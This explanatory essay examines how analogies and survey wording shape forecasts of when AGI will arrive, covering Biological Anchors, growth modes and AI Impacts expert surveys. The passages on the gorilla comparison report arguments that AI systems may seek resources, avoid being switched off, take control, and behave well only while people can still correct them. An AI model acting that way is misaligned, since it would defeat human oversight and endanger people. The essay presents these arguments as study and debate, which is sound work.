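The strongest objection is that electric motors could not redesign factories, but AI may be able to do the equivalent work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, when machines replaced muscle power and people moved to work that used their brains. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs.

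Ajeya Cotra put a more specific version to Narayanan in a debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She worries that AI companies will use their systems almost entirely for AI research until they have a system that can learn new work as flexibly as a person. The rest of the world would see little change until then, and a lot soon after. She adds that cautious users such as hospitals and law firms determine when the last job changes, but don't affect when someone first uses AI to do serious harm.

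Narayanan replied that an AI has to learn much of its work inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and people are reluctant to be experimented on. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor argue more generally that many of the limits on AI lie outside the system, in laws, customers and institutions, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

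Their position has since shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but now also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. The 2025 guide explained why the authors said little about self-improvement, while the 2026 article puts measuring progress towards it first on a research agenda. They think AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

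Kapoor and colleagues also treat the delays as something people can shorten. They ask, for example, how regulators could speed up clinical trials, which would still hold up new medicines for years even if AI made drug discovery faster. If such reforms can succeed, forecasters can still use electrification to predict where delays will arise, but it is a poor guide to how many years they will last.

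### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson uses a much longer record. In a 2000 paper, he fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. He calls these periods growth modes.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 909 years | 246-fold |
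| Industry | about 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The figure for industry is the model's growth rate for a fully industrial economy. The world economy grows more slowly because, in the model, it is still partly in the farming mode.

Hanson extrapolates from earlier economic revolutions, in which growth jumped from one steady rate to a far higher one when people found a new way to produce things. If the next jump were as large as the last two, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Output had grown a few hundredfold during each earlier growth mode, and he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. We cannot infer from the pattern what would cause the new mode. Hanson's favourite candidate is software copies of human brains, so even a correct forecast of the jump would not be a forecast of AGI built by machine learning.

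Three modes provide only two jumps, 246-fold and 144-fold. Two jumps are too few to show how much such jumps vary, even though these two are similar. If we treat them as a random sample and assume that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next jump runs from 0.5-fold, which would be a slowdown, to about 68,000-fold. The economy would then double in anywhere from about 12 years to less than an hour.

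Other forecasters fit the same history with smoothly accelerating growth instead of separate modes. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* cites a projection of this kind that implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. A related study defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. Someone who looks only at the last two centuries sees growth of a few per cent a year without acceleration, and would expect that to continue.

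Karnofsky says this objection makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But he replies that the steady period may be a temporary interruption. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could do research might restore it, because people can use extra output to build more computers and run more AI researchers. This causal argument supports the forecast more strongly than the curve does, but it depends on AI being able to replace people throughout research.

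Sceptics can make any dramatic claim about the present look absurd by choosing a class such as all human centuries, past and future. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the chance that this one matters most seems to be at most one in a thousand. Karnofsky, who had put that chance at 15 to 30%, answered that most past centuries had tiny populations and hardly any technological progress. If people start a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, each of those centuries has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one when it starts. By his own account, his estimate is still about a hundred times higher than this, and he has to justify the difference with evidence about this century in particular.

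### Brains and evolution

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as *Biological Anchors*, used biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. It assumed that an AI could match the brain's abilities if its developers used a comparable amount of computing. Cotra made several estimates of this amount, which she called anchors, and took a weighted average. She then estimated when developers could afford it.

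The lowest anchor is the computing a human brain does from birth to adulthood. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for about thirty years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, performs 10<sup>24</sup> in total. The highest anchor is the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, most of it by nematode worms. The anchors in between assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The computing needed to train it depends on how long each practice task lasts. A network that gets feedback once a week has to compute far more for each piece of feedback than one that gets it every second, so tasks a thousand times as long need about a thousand times as much computing.

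*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews how the report turned out. It starts from GPT-3, which needed about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020. Alexander says Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, would grow 3.6-fold a year. According to later data, it grew 10.7-fold a year. A simple calculation with constant growth shows how the anchor and the growth rate each affect the date.

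| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human upbringing | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2022 | 2021 |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 2036 | 2029 |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of hours to days | 10<sup>35</sup> | 2042 | 2032 |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of months | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2047 | 2035 |
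| All of animal evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2052 | 2037 |

The middle row uses Alexander's remark that developers had about twelve orders of magnitude to cross, and the rows on either side change the length of the tasks a thousandfold. The five anchors span thirty years at the slower growth rate, where each extra factor of ten adds 1.8 years, and sixteen years at the faster rate, where it adds one. The choice of anchor therefore matters less when computing grows faster. Alexander's article gives the evolutionary total as 10<sup>45</sup> instead of the usual 10<sup>41</sup>, a ten-thousandfold difference that adds only four to seven years.

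Cotra's own forecast was later than the middle row, partly because she expected spending on training to grow more slowly in later years. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, and attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion, not to new events. In 2023 Davidson added to the model the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put the newer data into Davidson's version, which moved the median to 2030.

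The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computing about 30% more effective each year, but the later data showed a gain of about 200%. Her main evidence was the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, which implies a gain of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't work on it directly, as they can on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and image recognition at the 2012 level was an easy task.

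This mistake was about a reference class, even though the model seemed to avoid them. Cotra compared progress on frontier AI with progress on an old image test because almost nobody had measured anything else. In the simple calculation, correcting this number alone moves the middle row from 2042 to 2033. Using the unadjusted image-recognition figure would have given 2038. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

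Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objects to the whole approach. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected human-level AI around then. Those supercomputers arrived in 2008 without human-level AI. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how quickly people learn to design intelligent systems, and how much computing AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first of these. Yudkowsky also expected new techniques to change the computing requirement so much that a forecast based on current techniques would be worthless.

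Karnofsky replied that the method is better at setting rough limits than at picking a date. If developers could build AGI even by very wasteful methods once they had enough computing power, the anchors suggest a time by which it should have arrived, and a cleverer technique would only make it arrive sooner. Alexander thinks events have mostly favoured Cotra on method, because no new technique has made the measurements irrelevant and progress since 2020 has come largely from effective computing. But he also credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI sooner. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before the 2050s, and Alexander thinks the first is happening.

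We can't yet say that 2030 was correct, since AGI as these forecasts define it has not arrived. One anchor has clearly failed, because developers passed 10<sup>24</sup> operations years ago without producing transformative AI. Alexander is unsure whether the average of the others is plausible because of good judgement or luck.

### The arrival of a more intelligent species

People who compare AI with a new species usually want to show that AI is dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Humans plan and work together better than gorillas do, and they took over most of the land that gorillas need without being stronger or setting out to harm them.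 If greater intelligence gave humans control, a more intelligent machine could take that control from them.

This argument doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, because the history of apes contains no information about how fast engineers will improve computers. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 can accept the comparison as readily as someone who expects it in 2028. At most, the comparison is relevant to what happens after AGI arrives. If the reference class is species that came to dominate the planet through intelligence, it also contains only one case. Adding invasive species or colonial conquests gives more cases, but in most of those the winners had other advantages, such as a lack of predators, better weapons or resistance to disease.

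Narayanan and Kapoor reject the gorilla comparison. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argue that human abilities come from mastering tools as well as from biology. People can use AI to make themselves more capable, which gorillas could not do with humans. Developers also choose what to train an AI to do, and companies decide what to let it control, whereas nobody designed humans to serve gorillas.

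Defenders of the comparison reply that AI could be dangerous without resembling an animal. Bostrom argued in 2012 that a system with almost any long-term goal has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve the goal, even if it has no evolved survival instinct. A defender who relies on this argument is using the gorillas only as an illustration. The dispute is then about whether training produces systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, and whether people would notice in time.

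### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and "reference class tennis"

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, whether a single AI project could improve its system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely, comparing advanced AI with the start of farming and industry. Both made growth far faster, but they spread from their inventors to other groups, so no inventor took over the world. Yudkowsky, who thought it quite possible, compared advanced AI with the evolution of the human brain, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could build cities and reach the Moon, leaving chimpanzees far behind.

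Hanson and Yudkowsky both had real cases to cite, and they shared one. The first humans begin Hanson's sequence of growth modes and are also Yudkowsky's main example. Hanson uses them to mark a change in the growth rate, while Yudkowsky uses them to show what a better brain can do. More examples of either kind would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about which resemblance was important.

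This stemmed from a disagreement about how intelligence works. Hanson thought ability comes mostly from many separate pieces of knowledge, which no project could produce alone and which firms would buy, sell and copy from one another. If so, AI should spread much as farming did. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make a system better at nearly everything, including improving itself, in which case the first project to find them could get far ahead before anyone copied it. Researchers can study this disagreement, unlike the choice between two historical analogies, for instance by measuring how far leading developers are ahead of their rivals and whether the gap grows as AI does more of the research.

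Yudkowsky came to call these exchanges "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own. He described three characteristics: many classes are available and everyone has a different favourite; the new thing is less like the cited cases than those cases are like one another; and people cite the class to end the discussion, as if looking at the details would be irrational. One of his examples was Karnofsky's suggestion that powerful AI might be a tool that only gives advice, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful AI differs far more from Google Maps than Google Maps does from a restaurant guide.

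Readers objected that two of the definition's three characteristics are faults, so accusing someone of playing reference class tennis already implies that they are reasoning badly. A person who thinks the AI really does resemble the earlier cases will deny that the label applies, so using it doesn't settle the disagreement. One reader joked that Yudkowsky could win by putting AI in the class of things best understood by ignoring reference classes.

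### Arguing from causal detail

Yudkowsky wants people to propose a specific course of events and discuss how each step would work. In contrast to the exchanges he disliked, he said he could disagree with Bostrom about a particular design and still have a productive conversation. The advantage over trading analogies is that people can examine a claim without settling whether the AI is more like a map or a gorilla. If someone claims that an AI that only answers questions would be safe, for example, others can ask who acts on the answers and how anyone would check them.

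The standard reply is that detailed forecasts have a poor record. A scenario with ten steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones happen, has only a 35% chance of happening in full, but the detail makes it more vivid and often more convincing. Kahneman's team had a plan for its textbook and still finished six years later than it predicted. Moravec studied the retina carefully but got the date for human-level AI wrong, and Cotra's long report seems to have put its median much too late.

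Yudkowsky accepts most of this about dates. He writes that people almost never predict the timing of a new development correctly until it is about two years away, and often not even then. He mentions that some people still thought powered flight and nuclear weapons were fifty years away when each was two years away. He thinks the skill is in finding the few features of the future that can be predicted without knowing the rest, such as the eventual arrival of AGI. His proposal is therefore better suited to arguments about how AI might behave than to forecasts of when it will arrive.

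Detailed forecasts of technology have sometimes been accurate. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario, *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about almost all of its implications, but they call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he has conceded this. Simple base rates can also fail badly. A forecast based on the rate at which mathematicians had solved famous conjectures over previous decades would have been wrong by a factor of about seventy within months of AI starting to contribute.

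People can also find and correct the errors in a detailed model. Crox could replace Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress with a better one and recalculate the date, and anyone who doubts his figure can do the same. Nobody can correct the comparison with gorillas this way, because it has no inputs to measure. Cotra's mistake also shows why detail cannot replace reference classes altogether. A model of causes still needs numbers, most of which come from earlier cases that its author has to choose. It is more useful to decide by causal argument what those cases must have in common with AI, and then use them to estimate the quantities.

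### A test for any comparison

Anyone who compares AI with something else can make the claim testable by naming the causal feature the two are supposed to share and saying what observation would show that AI lacks it.

| Comparison | Feature that AI must share | Observation that would show it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Gains have to wait while people reorganise work around the technology | AI trained mostly in simulations works reliably in ordinary businesses with little further learning or reorganisation |
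| Growth modes | A new way of producing things removes whatever was limiting growth | AI does most research and skilled work for years, but world output still grows by only a few per cent a year |
| Brains and evolution | Ability depends mainly on the amount of effective computing | Systems pass the required amount and still fall far short of people |
| A more intelligent species | More capable systems pursue goals of their own and can take control from people | Far more capable systems keep accepting correction, even when they could avoid it undetected |

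Narayanan and Cotra tried something like this in their debate. Narayanan agreed that it would count against his view if training on games and simulations carried over well to messy real tasks. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall quickly. Cotra asked what he would think if AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

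Observations like these are useful partly because they could come before AI has transformed the economy. The comparison with brains can also be tested as developers pass each anchor. Growth modes are harder to test, since output could stay on its old path until AI had replaced people in nearly every task that limits output. The species comparison is the hardest to test, because a system with its own goals might behave well while people could still correct it. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence against the comparison, and the clearest evidence for it might arrive too late to act on.

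## How question wording changes expert survey answers

Many AI forecasts come from surveys of researchers, who give dates or probabilities without having to say which past cases they have in mind. Their answers can shift by decades when the question is reworded, even if the event hardly changes. If the event stays the same, psychologists call the shift a framing effect. Framing effects are easier to measure than the effects of reference classes because survey designers can assign wordings at random, whereas forecasters choose their own comparisons.

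### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. All had published in the previous year at one of six leading conferences and journals. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only two of the conferences and had 352 and 738 respondents. Almost all the questions have stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are fairly comparable. Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 responded, though most groups did so at similar rates.

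AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of two formats for every question about timing. In the fixed-probabilities format, it asked how many years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, it asked how likely the event was to have happened by each of three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years away. In both formats, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

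The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, which gave them a probability for every year. They averaged these probabilities across people, and the date usually quoted is the year in which the average reaches 50%. This average may not match anyone's view. If half the respondents gave an event a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 10%, the published result would be 50%.

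### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

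In 2023, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered the FAOL question gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The earlier rounds had similar gaps.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

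The respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) about seventy years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The order is odd, as is the size of the gap. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

Answers to the two questions also changed differently over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Researchers' expectations therefore seemed either stable or much more doubtful, depending on which question one followed. In 2023 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48.

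AI Impacts ran another round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up respondents' expectations as "sooner than we thought". But at least one forecast seems to have moved later. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The 2023 respondents had expected this in 27 years, or about 2050. AI reached the milestone in November 2026 with a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

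The 2023 survey also allowed a third, less direct estimate of timing. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. For example, if an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the remaining distance would take another 20 at the same pace. Extending every respondent's pace gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI when asked directly and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. The agreement with the HLMI figure is limited evidence because each projection concerns a single area of AI, and the median respondent had worked in theirs for only five years.

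### Naming a year or naming a probability

Question format also affects the forecast date. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put the same chance on it within 34. The published figure of 24 years combines the two. Formats were assigned at random, so differences in respondents' expertise or optimism are unlikely to explain the gap.

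The raw answers show the effect without any fitted curves. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, lists these answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). The medians were as follows.

| What respondents had to estimate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
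| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), respondents gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years gave medians of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both formats, so the format cannot be the cause of that gap.

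The same pattern occurs with much narrower questions. When asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Other respondents, asked for the probability that machines would be able to do this by 2043, gave a median answer of only 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found an effect of format in every question about timing in the 2016 survey. It noted that psychologists had documented similar differences but had not established which format produces more accurate forecasts. AI Impacts therefore gives the two formats equal weight.

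Nobody has shown why asking experts for a year leads to earlier dates than asking them for a probability. One possible reason is that asking when an event will become 90% likely presupposes that it will become that likely at some point. People may also hesitate to write down a date centuries away, whereas someone asked for the probability by 2043 can write zero.

### Possible causes of the gap between tasks and occupations

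The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in more than one word, and AI Impacts randomised them as whole questions, without varying each difference separately. The survey therefore shows that the two questions produce different answers, but it cannot by itself show which differences are responsible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2023 paper, suggests several possible causes, and the published data provide some evidence about two of them.

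Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes, which would make their dates later, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap between the answers. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 34.7% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. If the two events are the same and any major disruption would prevent them, respondents would need to expect a roughly 65% chance of such a disruption within 20 years to account for the whole gap. They would need to expect an even higher chance if automation could sometimes happen despite a disruption. AI Impacts did not ask how likely disruption was, but few researchers can have been that pessimistic.

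Respondents may also have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mostly mental. Answers to another survey question are evidence against this being the main cause. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Health care, where much of the work is physical, came third with 56. Plumbers and builders were not among the top five categories.

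In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to be better at every task within 30 years, but expected it to take 109 years before machines could do the job of an AI researcher. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. An AI researcher works mostly at a desk, so robots' clumsiness cannot explain these answers. The gap between the task and occupation forecasts also appears with a single familiar job, which suggests that it does not come only from having to imagine the last job on earth.

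We can't tell from the survey whether question order affected forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL), because everyone who gave one had already answered questions about particular jobs. They had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an especially difficult occupation. Considering these jobs one by one may have made full automation seem more remote. AI Impacts could test this by omitting the earlier questions for a random half of respondents.

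It also cannot test whether people forecast adoption despite being told to think about feasibility. An occupation may bring to mind employers, unions and licensing boards in a way that a task does not. This misreading could easily produce a gap of several decades, since factories took about forty years to reorganise around electricity. AI Impacts could check for it by explicitly asking a separate group about adoption. If that group's dates resembled the FAOL dates, many people probably misread the original question.

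Question order and confusion with adoption therefore remain the most plausible of the suggested causes, partly because nobody has tested them. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

### Support theory and partition dependence

Psychologists have studied similar inconsistencies in simpler settings. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. In their account, people judge descriptions by how much evidence, or support, comes to mind for each. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

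P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge an event more likely when its description spells out what it includes, because the details remind them of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to a given cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

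Support theory offers a possible reason for the late FAOL dates. The preliminary questions spell out ways full automation could fail, since machines might learn to drive trucks and staff shops but not to perform surgery or do research. If success and failure begin with equal support, the judged chance of success is 50%. If listing the difficult jobs triples the support for failure, the chance falls to 25%. The HLMI question, which asks about every task, includes no such reminders, and some respondents may not have thought about the hardest tasks. In the 2023 survey, the forecast is an even chance of HLMI in 24 years, but an even chance in 27 years that AI will solve the famous mathematical problems, which are only one of the tasks HLMI covers.

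However, the theory fits only loosely. The preliminary questions also remind people of jobs that look easy to automate, and the theory doesn't predict which reminders will have more influence. The theory is also about judged probabilities, but half the respondents gave years.

The survey's questions about human extinction, which AI Impacts also varied at random, are a better match. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A different group gave a median chance of 10% that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. But the second question includes a mechanism, which makes the outcome easier to imagine. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

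AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasises how similar the answers to its extinction questions are, and a twofold difference is small compared with the gap in dates. Some wording changes make no detectable difference. When AI Impacts added research on bias to its examples of AI safety research, respondents were no more or less likely to say that society should give safety research higher priority.

Partition dependence is a related effect, in which people's probabilities drift towards an equal split between the possibilities the question suggests. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated it in 2003 with weather forecasts. They asked some people how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities, it will be or it won't. They asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the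 same, but an equal split gives it a probability of one half under the first wording and one seventh under the second, and people gave higher answers to the first.

A drift towards splitting probability equally between periods does not explain why the fixed-years format produces later dates. The HLMI question named 10, 20 and 40 years, which divides the future into four periods, the last covering everything after 40 years and the possibility of never. An equal split would give cumulative chances of 25%, 50% and 75%, but the median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. If respondents did drift towards an equal split, the drift made their dates earlier and the difference between the formats smaller.

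### "AI", "algorithm" and "LLM"

The name of a technology can also affect how people judge it. In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 members of the public. They described systems that make or support decisions using different terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" and "computer program". The term changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. The experiments measured lay people's opinions of existing kinds of software, so they do not show that the term would change an expert's forecast.

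No published study appears to have randomly varied whether a question about when machines will match humans says "LLM" or "AI". The definition of HLMI in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI refers only to "unaided machines", so the survey's dates are forecasts for any technique.

It could be hard to interpret an experiment that asked one group when an LLM would reach HLMI and another when any AI would. Lower probabilities for LLMs could simply reflect that LLMs are only one kind of AI, so only higher probabilities would prove a framing effect. A better experiment would ask everyone when machines of any kind will do every task, and vary only the introduction. One group might read about the progress of LLMs since 2018 and the other about the history of AI since 1956. Any reliable difference between the groups would then measure how much a suggested reference class changes a forecast.

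### Percentages, odds and scenarios

The largest known effect of question format in this field comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments and surveys. The institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

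Grace and colleagues note that the second group had also seen examples of the odds of unlikely events, so the study changed two things at once. The examples may have suggested what sort of number to give, while the percentage format may have discouraged answers far below 1%. Whatever the cause, neither number is a good measure of what college graduates believe, and most of them may have had no particular probability in mind until someone asked.

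Grace and colleagues expect any similar effect to be smaller among AI researchers, because researchers are more used to working with numbers. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that further examples of rare risks would not make researchers' answers fall sharply. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey did not test it with a "1 in X" version.

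The institute also had difficulty reporting an answer. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks the same experts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, compress years of research into days or weeks, outperform any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

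But the panel had been asked to forecast what share of its members would later say that reality most closely resembled each scenario, not to give those probabilities. After critics pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The corrected version states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

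Two experts could both answer 23% for the rapid scenario for different reasons. One might see a 23% chance that progress will be fast enough for the whole panel to choose "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. The other might be certain that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate". The second expert gives the rapid scenario, as described, no chance of happening. The figure can be treated as a probability, but only the probability that a randomly chosen panellist will pick "rapid". Because panellists choose the closest description, they might classify a world with superb AI programmers but no new cures for cancer as rapid.

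Partition dependence is a more serious concern here than in the questions about dates. Offering three scenarios can draw answers toward a third each, and 28%, 49% and 23% are not very far from that. If the institute had split rapid progress into two scenarios, the two together might well have received a larger share than the single scenario did. The institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel four scenarios instead of three.

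### How averaging moves the date

The way an analyst combines the answers also changes the result. When Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 forecasts, he treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, gave them equal weight, and used the median probability in each year instead of the mean. This gave a 50% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2073.

| How the 2023 answers are combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
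|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both with equal weight, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's table gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the 2116 in the published paper.)

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the forecast based on HLMI alone, even though half its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers. The switch from means to medians causes this. Suppose five researchers give an event chances of 0%, 1%, 2%, 60% and 90% by 2040. The mean is about 31% but the median is only 2%, because two confident people raise the mean. For 2100, the same five might give 5%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The mean is then 78% and the median 95%, because one doubter lowers the mean. Using medians makes an event look less likely in the early years and more likely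 in the later ones. Adamczewski finds this pattern in every question he examined.

The difference is largest for FAOL because researchers disagree about it so sharply. Their fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, so neither the mean nor the median describes the group well.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a useless result, because a few respondents wrote enormous numbers. The mean answer for the number of years until FAOL had a 50% chance was about 784,000, while the median was 70. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For answers of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. Replacing 1% with 0.1% lowers the ordinary mean only to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric result to 1.0%. The geometric method fails when anyone answers 0%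 or 100%, as many respondents did.

The combined forecasts hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the fitted gamma distributions with curves of his own design that match every answer exactly. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot always pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

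He chose medians mainly for convenience and has very little confidence that they are better than means. He is moderately confident about combining the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). He argues that readers will remember one number whatever is published, and that two separate dates let people choose the one they like. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

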